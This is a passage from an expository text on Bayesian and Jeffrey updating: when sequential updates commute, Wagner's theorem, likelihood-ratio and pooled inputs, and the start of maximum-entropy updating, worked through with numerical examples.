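| a (left-handed woman) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| b (left-handed man) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| c (right-handed woman) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| d (right-handed man) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The report about handedness leaves the probability of a woman at 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, where it started. So in either order, the report about sex moves "woman" from 0.5 to 0.7, which multiplies the probability of each woman by 1.4 and of each man by 0.6. Similarly, the report about handedness always multiplies the probability of each left-handed suspect by 1.6 and of each right-handed suspect by 0.4. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so the final probabilities are the same either way.

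Diaconis and Zabell call two updates Jeffrey independent when each leaves the probabilities of the other's partition unchanged. They proved that two Jeffrey updates commute exactly when they are Jeffrey independent. To see why, take a cell E of one partition, to which a report gives the new probability e, and a cell F of the other, to which a report gives f. Write mid(F) for the probability of F after the E-report alone, and mid(E) for the probability of E after the F-report alone. The overlap of E and F then ends with one of these probabilities:

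- with the E-report first: old(E and F) × e × f / [old(E) × mid(F)]
- with the F-report first: old(E and F) × e × f / [mid(E) × old(F)]

The two lines differ only in their denominators. If the updates are Jeffrey independent, mid(F) equals old(F) and mid(E) equals old(E), so the lines agree. Conversely, if the lines agree for every pair of cells, then mid(F) / old(F) equals mid(E) / old(E) for every pair, so this ratio is the same for all the cells. Probabilities add up to 1 before and after an update, so the ratio must be 1, and neither report has changed the probabilities of the cells in the other's partition.

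This second half of the argument assumes that no report gives a probability of 0 or 1, because two certainties commute even when each changes the probability of the other. The mathematician Carl Wagner excludes such reports in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* by stating the theorem for distributions that give every possibility a positive probability. The argument also needs every cell of one partition to overlap every cell of the other. Otherwise, two identical reports on one partition would be a counterexample. They commute because the second changes nothing, even though the first changes the partition's probabilities.

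Jeffrey independence depends on the numbers in the reports as well as on the partitions. Diaconis and Zabell showed that it holds for all numbers exactly when the partitions are independent under the old beliefs. Handedness and sex are independent in this way among the four suspects. If the partitions are dependent, learning some cell E changes the probability of some cell F, so a report that puts nearly all its weight on E will also change the probability of F.

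For two yes-or-no questions this leaves almost no room for luck. If the answers are dependent, any report that changes the probability of one also changes the probability of the other, and the order matters. With three or more cells, particular reports can still commute. Suppose a box holds 18 tomatoes:

| | Sour | Mild | Sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 1 | 2 | 3 |

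Size and flavour are dependent, since half of the small tomatoes are sour and a sixth of the large ones are. But a report that gives "middling" 0.8 and the other two sizes 0.1 each leaves every flavour at one third, because the flavour differences between small and large tomatoes cancel. A report that gives "mild" 0.6 and the other flavours 0.2 each also leaves every size at one third, so the two reports commute. If the flavour report instead gives "sour" 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, it raises "small" from one third to 0.4, and order matters again.

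### A case where order changes the answer

Suppose a flood-warning system tracks rain in two neighbouring villages, Ashby and Barton. Let A be "it rained in Ashby last night" and B be "it rained in Barton last night". The villages usually have the same weather, so the system starts with probability 0.45 that it rained in both, 0.45 that it rained in neither, 0.05 that it rained only in Ashby, and 0.05 that it rained only in Barton. It then receives two reports, one setting the probability of B to 0.9 and the other setting the probability of A to 0.1.

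If the Barton report comes first, the system raises B from 0.5 to 0.9 by multiplying the two cells with rain in Barton by 1.8 and the two without by 0.2. This also raises A, from 0.5 to 0.82, because rain in Barton makes rain in Ashby likely. When the Ashby report arrives, the system has to lower A from 0.82 to 0.1, so it multiplies the cells with rain in Ashby by 0.1 / 0.82, about 0.12, and the others by 0.9 / 0.18 = 5.

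If the Ashby report comes first, A falls from 0.5 to 0.1, which lowers B to 0.18. The Barton report then raises B to 0.9 by multiplying the probability of each cell with rain in Barton by 5 and that of every other cell by about 0.12.

| | Start | Barton report first: after one report | Barton report first: after both | Ashby report first: after one report | Ashby report first: after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
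| Rain in both | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.450 |
| Ashby only | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Barton only | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.450 | 0.09 | 0.450 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.450 | 0.81 | 0.099 |
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Probability of B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

If the Barton report comes first, the system ends with A at 0.10 and B at 0.55. If the Ashby report comes first, it ends with A at 0.45 and B at 0.90. A system that warns any village whose probability of rain is above 0.4 would warn only Barton in the first case and both villages in the second.

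Both orders give a probability of 0.45 to rain in Barton only, the one combination that fits both reports. They differ in how they divide the remaining 0.55. Most of it goes to rain in neither village if the Ashby report comes last, and to rain in both if the Barton report comes last.

This happens because the later report has to move the odds further. When the Ashby report arrives first, it moves the odds of A from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 9, a Bayes factor of 1/9. When it arrives after the Barton report, the odds of A have already risen to about 4.6 to 1, and bringing them down to 1 to 9 takes a Bayes factor of 1/41. Similarly, the Barton report has a factor of 9 if it comes first and 41 if it comes last. The rule therefore treats the later report as more than four times as strong as it would have been on its own, and never reapplies the earlier report to restore its figure.

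*Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) extends Jeffrey's rule to six-valued probabilities, for information that may be contradictory or incomplete, and finds that the order of updates can still change the result.

### Is this a defect?

Many philosophers have found this result troubling because the two sequences seem to contain the same evidence, and the order in which someone happens to receive evidence has no bearing on whether it rained. Wagner traces the complaint to two principles. The first, which he considers uncontroversial, is that if the same new learning prompts the updates in both sequences, the final beliefs should be the same. The second, which he calls "profoundly mistaken", is that the same new learning should always be represented by the same new probabilities.

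Jeffrey and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already discussed this mistake in letters in the late 1950s. Carnap pointed out that a new probability depends on all of an agent's evidence, including the evidence behind the old probability. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on rain in Barton has learned something that favours rain by 9 to 1, while someone who moves from 0.18 to 0.9 has learned something that favours it by 41 to 1. They both end at 0.9 because they started with different probabilities, and it would be odd if such different evidence had the same effect on all their other beliefs.

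Hartry Field made the point again in 1978 and looked for a way to represent what the new evidence contributes by itself. In modern terms, his answer amounts to using Bayes factors. Wagner proves that if each piece of evidence has the same Bayes factors in both sequences, the final beliefs agree. He also considers sequences with the same new probabilities in both orders, like the two for the villages, where the Bayes factors match exactly when the updates are Jeffrey independent. This makes Carnap's reply much stronger, because if the order of such updates changes the final beliefs, the evidence was different by this measure.

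Jeffrey once made the easy mistake of measuring evidence by the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of new to old odds. A ratio of probabilities doesn't carry over from one starting point to another. For example, evidence that doubles a probability of 0.3 can't double a probability of 0.6, because the result would be greater than 1. When Jeffrey applied his ratios in reverse order to a small example, the intermediate "probabilities" added up to 441/437, slightly more than 1. Wagner reports that Jeffrey found he could fix this by rescaling at each step, but never discussed the fix in print.

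The philosopher Balázs Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, reaches Carnap's conclusion in a different way. Alice and Bob both give probability 2/3 to rain. They think that RoboCop will get wet with probability 1/2 if it rains and won't get wet otherwise. Alice lowers her probability of rain to 1/2 and then raises her probability of a wet RoboCop to 1/2. Bob makes the same two changes in the opposite order. Alice ends with probability 1/2 that RoboCop gets wet, and Bob with 1/3. Each person's second change cancels the first, returning Alice to 2/3 for rain and Bob to 1/3 for a wet RoboCop.

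Suppose both of them changed their minds about rain by looking at the sky, and about RoboCop by noticing holes in his umbrella. Gyenis argues that they can't have seen the same sky and the same holes. Bob's probability of rain had risen to 3/4 by the time he looked up, so he needed a clearer sky than Alice did to bring it down to 1/2. To make the argument precise, Gyenis adds propositions about what each of them saw and treats every step as ordinary conditioning on one of these. If learning two such propositions in turn amounts to learning both together, the order can't matter. Alice and Bob ended with different beliefs, so they must have learned different propositions. Gyenis credits the intuition to Osherson.

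Marc Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defended Jeffrey's rule on the grounds that reversing its inputs doesn't reverse the experiences that produced them. A person who has just heard that Ashby stayed dry needs a much better look at the wet streets of Barton to become 0.9 confident that it rained there than a person who started at 0.5. The examples of Alice and Bob and of the two villages don't contain the same experiences in two orders, so they give no reason to reject the rule if we require only that the order of experiences make no difference.

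The philosopher Lisa Cassell later reassessed this argument and found that it doesn't fully defend Jeffrey's framework. In ordinary conditioning, the input "it rained in Barton" is the same whatever the agent believed beforehand, and such inputs commute. If Lange is right, an input to Jeffrey's rule mixes new experience with old belief. So the rule is defective either because its inputs don't commute or because they are the wrong kind of input.

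Cassell's criticism seems partly right, since defending the arithmetic as Carnap does means accepting that a new probability is a poor record of new evidence. It is harder to say what a better record would be for a person. How strongly a glimpse of something red favours "red" depends on what the observer believes about the lamps, so even a statement of strength reflects some background belief, though less than a new probability does.

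Diaconis and Zabell took a more practical view. They did not regard noncommutativity as a real problem for successive Jeffrey updates, provided that the agent checks the rigidity condition at every stage. The example of the villages shows how much work this check has to do. After the Barton report, the probability of rain in Barton is about 0.99 if it rained in Ashby and 0.5 if it didn't. Before using Jeffrey's rule on "A is now 0.1", the agent has to ask whether both figures still hold in the light of the new evidence. If they do, B must come out at

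0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55

and an agent who accepts both figures should have no complaint about the result. An almost certainly dry night in Ashby is a good reason to doubt the report of rain in Barton.

The agent might instead think that the probability of rain in Barton is still 0.9, whatever happened in Ashby. Then the probability of rain in Barton given a dry Ashby must be at least 0.89. The old figure of 0.5 is out of date, so rigidity fails and the agent shouldn't apply the formula to this partition. On this view, a surprising result after a sequence of updates means that the agent skipped a check somewhere, and reversing the order is one way to detect the omission.

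### A system that receives only the numbers

The defences given by Carnap, Lange, and Diaconis and Zabell all suit an agent who arrives at new probabilities by judgement. Such an agent wouldn't write down 0.9 for Barton in both orders unless the evidence called for it. After the same look at the same streets, someone who had already heard about Ashby would have settled on a lower number. But a sensor's message that "B is now 0.9" contains the same number whether it arrives before or after the message about Ashby. The message is based on the same readings in both cases, so the final beliefs ought to agree, but under Jeffrey's rule they differ.

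How the flood-warning system should update depends on how the senders reached their figures. Suppose the observer in Ashby had already read the Barton report and took it into account when settling on 0.1. The system should then process the Barton report first, even if the network delivers it second. If the Ashby observer's evidence also bears on Barton only through the weather in Ashby, the right probabilities are 0.10 for Ashby and 0.55 for Barton. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013), which replaces probabilities with coarse ranks of surprise, calls an input like the Ashby figure "all things considered" and notes that order can matter when the propositions are dependent.

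Suppose that each observer started from 0.5 and looked only at their own village. The evidence is 9 to 1 for rain in Barton and 9 to 1 against rain in Ashby, whichever report comes first. Jeffrey's rule gives the later report a strength of 41 to 1, so both orders produce the wrong beliefs. The system could avoid this by entering each report as a likelihood ratio. Suppose instead that a single forecaster has studied both villages and holds both figures at once. The system then has to find beliefs that fit both reports, because applying Jeffrey's rule once to each report leaves one of the figures wrong in either order.

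In all these cases, the messages are the same, and each contains only a proposition and a number. A system that sees nothing else can't tell whether the Ashby report should lower its probability of rain in Barton, so it can't carry out the check that Diaconis and Zabell relied on. *Updating Probabilities* indicates how much more it would need to know. For Jeffrey conditioning to give the same answer as conditioning in a larger space that includes the possible observations, a proposition reported at 0.9 must have probability 0.9 given that this report arrived. The process that produces the reports must also satisfy a condition on how observations depend on the state of the world. Together, these requirements are stricter than those for ordinary conditioning, and *Updating Probabilities* finds few interesting situations that meet them. In the most realistic ones, all the observations concern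 the same partition, which isn't true of rain in two villages.

The system can at least find out when order matters. Jeffrey independence depends only on the system's beliefs and the numbers in the reports, so the system can check before each update whether one report would change the probabilities on the other's partition. It can also run a small batch of reports in both orders and compare the results. If the probability of rain in Ashby comes out at 0.10 one way and 0.45 the other, the reports alone don't determine the answer, and the system should ask for more information or keep both answers open. Munk and colleagues add that if the receiver's joint model gives zero probability to getting both reports at once, the model itself may be wrong.

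These checks can detect the problem, but they can't show which of two differing answers is right. To choose between them, the system needs to know what each sender had already taken into account. A designer can require senders to include this with the probability they report, for example by listing the earlier reports they had read and their starting probability. Without this information, the system's belief depends partly on the order of the message queue, so anyone who can reorder the queue can change the belief without altering any reports.

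## Entering evidence as a likelihood ratio

When a report gives the strength of the evidence instead of a new probability, the updater can enter it as a likelihood ratio. The final beliefs then don't depend on the order of the reports. The hard part is finding the right ratio, which can depend on what the updater already knows, including which reports it has used.

### Multiplying and rescaling

Take a partition E1, ..., En and give each cell a factor proportional to the probability of the evidence if that cell is true. Call the factors f1, ..., fn. The updater multiplies the probability of every possibility by the factor of its cell, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1 again:

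new(A) = [f1 × old(A and E1) + ... + fn × old(A and En)] / [f1 × old(E1) + ... + fn × old(En)]

Only the ratios between the factors matter, because the division cancels any common multiple. Evidence that favors "red" by 4 to 1 can be entered as factors of 4 and 1 or 0.8 and 0.2. Factors of 1 and 0 give ordinary conditioning.

The update leaves probabilities conditional on each cell unchanged, so it needs the same rigidity check as Jeffrey conditioning. For a single update, the two rules are interchangeable, because dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives the factors. Munk and colleagues note that the choice between them matters only for which algorithm to use. The rules differ when the same report reaches an updater with other beliefs. Jeffrey conditioning gives that updater the same new probabilities by changing the factors, whereas this rule applies the same factors and lets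 the new probabilities depend on the updater's old ones.

Suppose a second report assigns factors g1, ..., gm to the cells of another partition, F1, ..., Fm. The new probability of a possibility in both Ei and Fj is then its old probability times fi times gj, divided by the sum of these products over all possibilities. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, because multiplying by fi and then gj is the same as multiplying by gj and then fi.

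In the two-village example, the flood-warning system starts with a prior that Ashby and Barton probably have the same weather. It now enters its two reports as likelihood ratios of 9 to 1 for rain in Barton and 9 to 1 against rain in Ashby.

| | Start | Factor from the Barton report | Factor from the Ashby report | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both | 0.45 | 9 | 1 | 4.05 | 0.332 |
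| Ashby only | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Barton only | 0.05 | 9 | 9 | 4.05 | 0.332 |
| Neither | 0.45 | 1 | 9 | 4.05 | 0.332 |

The system ends with probability 0.34 for rain in Ashby and 0.66 for rain in Barton, whichever report arrives first. Both are closer to 0.5 than the 0.1 and 0.9 that the reports would have produced alone, because rain in one village is evidence of rain in the other, and one report is evidence for rain while the other is evidence against it. If the system warns any village above 0.4, it now warns only Barton.

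*Euclidean Properties of Bayesian Updating* (Chauvin, 2021) proves a kind of converse. It covers update rules of any sort, including ones whose beliefs are phrases such as "the risk is small". Suppose the order of the inputs never matters, different starting beliefs always lead to different final beliefs, and repeating an input always produces a new belief. Under some further technical conditions, one can then relabel the beliefs as probabilities so that the rule becomes Bayes' theorem and each input becomes a log likelihood ratio. In Chauvin's example of a rule that fails, a man calls the flood risk "high" after any rainy month and "low" after any dry one, so a second rainy month in a row doesn't change his belief. Jeffrey updates on a single partition fail in the same way, since a second "red is now 0.8" changes nothing.

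### Field, Pearl, and Jeffrey and Hendrickson

Hartry Field introduced this way of writing Jeffrey's rule in 1978. For a partition with two cells and evidence that favors the first 9 to 1, his factors are 3 and 1/3. In general, a cell's factor is the geometric mean of its Bayes factors against every cell, including itself, so the factors always multiply to 1. Field wrote each factor as an exponential, and Wagner reports that he took the exponent to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus.

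The computer scientist Judea Pearl arrived at the same arithmetic in 1988 while designing Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which variables depend directly on which others. In his method, virtual evidence, the modeller adds an unnamed event that depends only on the uncertain variable, then conditions on that event. For the tomato, the event might have probability 0.8 if the tomato is red and 0.2 if it isn't. The modeller doesn't have to say what the event was, and existing software for conditioning can do the calculation. Munk and colleagues point out that the modeller can also always add such an event without contradicting the model. New probabilities can contradict the model, as they did when the classifier never gave "red" less than 0.6 in a crate where only a fifth of the tomatoes were red.

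Jeffrey and Michael Hendrickson used a simpler set of factors in a paper on pathology published shortly afterwards. They gave the first cell a factor of 1 and every other cell its Bayes factor against the first. The pathologist whose probabilities for three diagnoses moved from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 has factors of 1, 1 and 3. Suppose a colleague starts at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and learns the same thing from the same slide. Multiplying by 1, 1 and 3 and rescaling gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The colleague's probability of a benign tumour, the third diagnosis, is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the first pathologist.

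Wagner turned this into a general principle, the uniformity rule. As Petersen (2008) summarizes it in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, if two people learn the same thing, their odds between any two basic possibilities must change by the same factor. All three sets of numbers satisfy the rule because they differ only by a constant factor.

### Wagner's theorem

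The multiplication shows that if the Bayes factors are the same in both orders, the final beliefs are the same too. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) proves the converse, provided that for any two cells of one partition, some cell of the other overlaps both.

The village example shows why. The Barton report multiplies the probabilities of all the cases with rain in Barton by the same number, so it can't change the ratio of "rain in both" to "Barton only". Any change in that ratio must come from the Ashby report, so we can calculate that report's strength from the first and last beliefs alone. Under Jeffrey conditioning, the ratio starts at 9 to 1 and ends at 1 to 1 if the Ashby report came first, a factor of 1/9, or at about 0.22 to 1 if it came last, a factor of 1/41. If the two sequences had ended in the same beliefs, these factors would have been equal.

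The argument fails when both reports concern the same proposition, because no cell of one partition overlaps two cells of the other. Suppose two reports on "red" have factors of 16 and 1/4 in one order, and 2 and 2 in the other. Both orders multiply the odds by 4, although each report's factor changes with the order.

Wagner concludes that noncommutativity has caused "much unjustified concern". Order matters when Jeffrey updates are chained in the usual way, with rigidity applied to the latest beliefs at each step. Philosophers have developed two other models of a sequence that extend the rigidity condition and give the same result in any order. In any model where each step is a Jeffrey update and the partitions overlap enough, Wagner's theorem implies that the result is independent of order only if every report has the same Bayes factors in both positions.

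### Jeffrey's ratios

Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method and mistakenly used ratios of probabilities instead of odds. Wagner's corrected version of Jeffrey's example shows where this goes wrong. Outcomes 1 to 4 start with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A first report raises the probability of "1 or 2" from 0.3 to 0.5, which multiplies it by 5/3 and the probability of "3 or 4" by 5/7. This lowers "1 or 4" from 0.5 to 19/42, or about 0.452. A second report raises "1 or 4" back to 0.5, which multiplies it by 21/19 and "2 or 3" by 21/23. Jeffrey proposed applying the same four ratios in reverse order.

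| Outcome | Start | Original order, after both reports | Reverse order, after the second report alone | The same step, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1842 | 0.1105 | 0.1095 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3043 | 0.1826 | 0.1810 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1957 | 0.2739 | 0.2714 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3158 | 0.4421 | 0.4381 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.0091 | 1 |

The fourth column isn't a probability distribution because it sums to more than 1. Multiplying by the ratios 21/19 and 21/23 would keep the total at 1 if "1 or 4" had a probability of 0.452, but it starts at 0.5, so the gain on one side exceeds the loss on the other.

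Rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 1 but changes the ratios. The probability of "1 or 4" grows by a factor of 1.095 instead of 1.105, while its odds grow by 23/19, as in the original order. Applying the first report's ratios and rescaling again gives the final beliefs in the third column. Rescaling therefore works because it preserves Bayes factors rather than the ratios that Jeffrey meant to hold fixed. Wagner finds it ironic that Jeffrey already had Bayes factors from his paper with Hendrickson and could have used them to solve the problem.

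### Entering the same evidence twice

Daniel Garber raised an influential objection to Field's rule in 1980. Suppose someone glimpses a tablecloth in a dim room, and the glimpse favours green over blue by 3 to 2. The probability of green rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Further glimpses add no new information, but if each has the same factor, the probability reaches 0.88 after five glimpses and 0.98 after ten, because ten factors of 1.5 give odds of about 58 to 1.

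This is a strong objection to Field's interpretation, in which the stimulus fixes the factor, but it doesn't affect the mathematics. Wagner complains that the objection led philosophers to ignore the mathematics too. The factor for the tenth glimpse is the probability of that glimpse if the cloth is green, divided by its probability if the cloth is blue, in both cases given the first nine glimpses.

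Suppose a green cloth looks greenish under any lamp, a blue cloth looks greenish only under a tinted lamp, and two lamps in three are tinted. The first greenish glimpse has a factor of 1 divided by 2/3, or 3 to 2. If the lamp stays the same, the cloth will look greenish again whatever its colour, so every later glimpse has a factor of 1 and the probability of green stays at 0.6. But if someone replaces the lamp at random before each glimpse, every glimpse is fresh evidence and the probability after ten is 0.98, even though the glimpses could look identical in both cases.

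Chauvin requires that repeated inputs keep changing the belief, which is the property Garber objected to. This requirement is appropriate when each input represents fresh evidence, so someone has to recognise repeats of the same evidence before entering them.

An agent's current beliefs don't show whether it has already counted a piece of evidence. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a philosophical blog post, describes a viewer whose first glimpse of a cloth raises the probability that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4. A second, identical glimpse should change almost nothing, but the viewer can't tell from the 0.4 alone whether it came from such a glimpse or from something else. The post argues that memory would not solve the problem for an agent who can't describe the experience precisely enough to recognise it.

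An AI system can better avoid counting the same evidence twice if it records which messages it has used and where they came from. Exact copies are then easy to catch. Two articles based on the same press release are harder to catch, because their wording differs and one may contain something new. If one does, the system needs a likelihood ratio for the new part alone.

### Weisberg's dilemma

In the paper that introduced the red jelly bean, Jonathan Weisberg used Wagner's theorem to pose a dilemma. If the order of two experiences should make no difference, each must have the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second. But under holism, the force of an experience depends on background beliefs, which the other experience may have changed. So a rule that attaches a fixed input to each experience can't be both commutative and sensitive to background beliefs.

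Suppose a person glimpses the tablecloth, which looks greenish, and also learns that the lamp is tinted. A cloth of either colour looks greenish under a tinted lamp, so the glimpse is no evidence of its colour and the probability of green should end at 0.5. The table compares three ways of entering the glimpse.

| How the glimpse enters | Final probability of green: glimpse, then lamp | Final probability of green: lamp, then glimpse |
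|---|---|---|
| Always 3 to 2 on colour | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On colour, with a factor that depends on current beliefs about the lamp | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| On colour and lamp together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first method gives the same result in either order but doesn't account for the lamp. The second accounts for the lamp only if the person learns about it before the glimpse. Learning about it afterward has no effect, as with the jelly bean.

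The third method avoids both problems. It assigns a factor of 0 to a blue cloth under an untinted lamp and a factor of 1 to the other three combinations. After the glimpse, the probability of green is 0.6, and the probability of a tinted lamp rises from 2/3 to 0.8. Learning that the lamp is tinted then returns the probability of green to 0.5. This method also handles Garber's repetitions, because entering the same factors again changes nothing.

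Wagner (2011) gives this kind of answer to Weisberg in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* The blog post adds that an experience need not always affect the same partition. Someone who already knows the cloth is green may learn only about the lamp. The post also notes that finer partitions weaken a main argument for Jeffrey's rule, which is that people can't write down a proposition that captures everything they saw. A partition that covers the lighting, the viewer's eyes and even the possibility of dreaming is hardly easier to write down.

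Gallow responds to Weisberg's argument by proposing a new update rule. He traces the problem to theory-dependent evidence, meaning evidence whose content depends on which background theory is true. His rule is meant for such evidence and has ordinary conditioning as a special case.

For a machine, the dilemma matters mostly for the design of interfaces. If a camera module sends only "3 to 2 for green", the receiving system can't withdraw that evidence correctly when it receives information about the lamp. The module should send a factor for each combination of colour and lighting, or the system should keep the original reading and recalculate.

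### Another agent's probability

Other agents usually report probabilities, not likelihood ratios, so the receiver needs a way to convert them. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider a newspaper reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then reads a columnist who says 80%. The reader first combines the two numbers, then uses Jeffrey conditioning to adjust other beliefs, such as whether the candidate's party will win a majority.

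Averaging gives 60%. Multiplicative pooling, which Pettigrew and Weisberg call "upco", multiplies the two probabilities for the candidate, does the same for the two probabilities against, and rescales:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73

This is the same as treating the columnist's 80% as a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. The reader's odds start at 2 to 3 and end at 8 to 3.

Suppose the reader then finds a second column, which gives a candidate for another seat a 60% chance. Before reading either column, the reader gives probability 0.3 to both candidates winning, 0.1 to only the first, 0.2 to only the second and 0.4 to neither. With multiplicative pooling, the first candidate ends at 0.76 and the second at 0.72 in either order. With averaging, the second candidate ends at 0.59 if the reader takes the second column last and at 0.63 if the reader takes it first. Gardiner,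 in *The Commutativity of Evidence*, raises a similar problem for the view that one should move towards the opinion of an equally competent person who disagrees. As that view is usually understood, the result of adjusting to several such people in turn can depend on their order.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplicative pooling is the only rule with four particular properties under which the two-step procedure commutes for all probabilities. The result must rise with one party's probability when the other's is 1/2, two probabilities of 1/2 must give 1/2, small changes must not cause jumps, and the rule must be symmetric, so that swapping the two probabilities makes no difference. Commuting alone is too weak a requirement, because a reader who ignores every column also ends with the same beliefs in any order. The symmetry requirement rules out this reader, but it also limits the theorem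 to sources that are as competent and well informed as the receiver. Pettigrew and Weisberg also accept that order should sometimes matter, for example when a pundit is insulted by being asked second and gives wild answers as a result.

The theorem leaves open whether 4 to 1 is the right strength for a particular columnist. If the reader and the columnist both say 80%, multiplicative pooling gives 94%. This is correct if each began at even odds and they found separate evidence, but too high if they read the same poll. A more general conversion divides out whatever the source started from:

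factor = source's odds now / source's odds before its separate evidence

Suppose both had read a poll that by itself justified 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The columnist's separate evidence then has a factor of 4 divided by 7/3, or about 1.7. This should move the reader from 80% to about 87%. The reader has to know about the poll to make this calculation.

### Correction and improvement

Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as a way to correct beliefs and Pearl's virtual-evidence rule as a way to improve them. Jeffrey's rule leaves beliefs unchanged if the report matches what the receiver already believed, while Pearl's leaves them unchanged if the report is equally likely under either hypothesis.

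A fifth of the tomatoes in the assistant's crate are red, so a report of "red, 0.2" changes nothing under Jeffrey's rule, and "red, 0.5" changes nothing under Pearl's. A report between these values raises the probability of "red" under Jeffrey's rule and lowers it under Pearl's. For example, given "red, 0.3", Jeffrey's rule raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, while Pearl's treats the report as evidence of 7 to 3 against red and lowers the probability to about 0.10. The probability of "ripe" starts at 0.25 and rises to 0.31 under Jeffrey's rule but falls to 0.19 under Pearl's.

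The rules can also disagree about evidence that is certain. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, give the example of a disease that affects 5% of people and a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone tests positive twice and negative once. Entering the results one after another by Pearl's rule gives a 64% chance of disease. Treating them as a distribution, two thirds positive and one third negative, and applying Jeffrey's rule gives 33%. With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative, Pearl's rule gives practically 100% and Jeffrey's still gives 33%.

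Jacobs and Stein suggest that the choice depends on whether the question is about an individual or a population. For one patient whose three tests err independently, 64% is right. The 33% is right for some populations but not all. Suppose a clinic tests many people once and selects two people who tested positive for every one who tested negative. About 49% of the positives and under 1% of the negatives have the disease, so a third of the selected group has it. But if two thirds of an entire town tested positive, 33% would be far too low. About 73% of the town would have to be diseased to produce that many positives, and the 49% would no longer hold. Knowing that the question is about a population is therefore not enough to tell whether Jeffrey's rule applies, which still depends on whether the rigidity condition holds.

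### A test for "80%"

On its own, "red, 0.8" could be a new probability or the strength of the evidence. A designer can find out which by running the classifier on two crates with different shares of red tomatoes and counting how many of the tomatoes labelled 0.8 in each crate are really red.

| What the 0.8 means | Share really red, in a crate that is 20% red | Share really red, in a crate that is 50% red |
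|---|---|---|
| A probability already adjusted to the crate | 80% | 80% |
| Evidence of 4 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| A probability based on training images of which 20% were red | 80% | 94% |

In the first case, the assistant can adopt 0.8 as its new probability and use Jeffrey's rule, provided it has no other evidence about that tomato. It should instead enter a likelihood ratio of 4 in the second case and 16 in the third. One crate isn't enough to distinguish the three meanings, because each crate alone gives the same result for two of them.

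When an unfamiliar agent gives a probability of 0.8 in a single remark, the assistant has to ask what probability the agent started from and whether it has already taken the assistant's evidence into account. If the agent knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can adopt the 0.8. If the agent started at 0.5 and used only separate evidence, the assistant should enter a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If the agent doesn't answer, the assistant can calculate both results and check whether they lead to different decisions.

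## Maximum-entropy updating

Maximum-entropy updating is the rule for reports that only constrain belief, such as the grower's figure for the average weight of the tomatoes, or a forecaster's figures for two villages, which must both hold at once. It covers nearly every kind of constraint and gives the same results as conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning where those apply. For some ordinary reports, though, it moves belief in a direction the updater could have predicted before the report came.

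### The closest beliefs that fit

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new distribution lies from an old one. For each possibility w, take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights:

D(new, old) = the sum over all w of new(w) × ln[new(w) / old(w)]

The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For example, moving a proposition's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 gives 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or about 0.131. Moving it from 0.5 to 1 gives ln 2, or about 0.693. Hartmann notes in *Learning Causal Conditionals* that the measure isn't symmetrical, so it isn't strictly a distance. Moving the probability back from 0.75 to 0.5, for instance, gives about 0.144 rather than 0.131.

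Maximum-entropy updating replaces the old distribution with the one that has the least relative entropy to it among those that satisfy the new constraint. If the old distribution is uniform, the new one also has the greatest entropy among those, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The method's name comes from this case.

Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, trace the idea to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only certain averages should adopt the distribution of greatest entropy that fits them. Jaynes used the idea to choose a starting distribution, and later writers turned it into a rule for updating one. P. M. Williams argued for it as the general principle of belief change in *Bayesian Conditionalization and the Principle of Minimum Information* (1980).

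In the same year, John Shore and Rodney Johnson derived the rule from four axioms. The answer must be unique. It must not depend on the coordinates used to describe the possibilities. Separate information about two independent systems must give the same result whether one updates on each system alone or on both together. Information about one group of possibilities must give the same proportions within that group whether one treats the group by itself or as part of the whole. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, find such criteria plausible but not compelling. The last axiom also settles only the proportions within a group, not the group's total probability, and the rule's most disputed answers concern that total.

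### Partitions and averages

When a report gives probabilities for a partition, the rule agrees with Jeffrey's. Relative entropy splits into a part for the change in the cells' own probabilities and a part for changes inside the cells:

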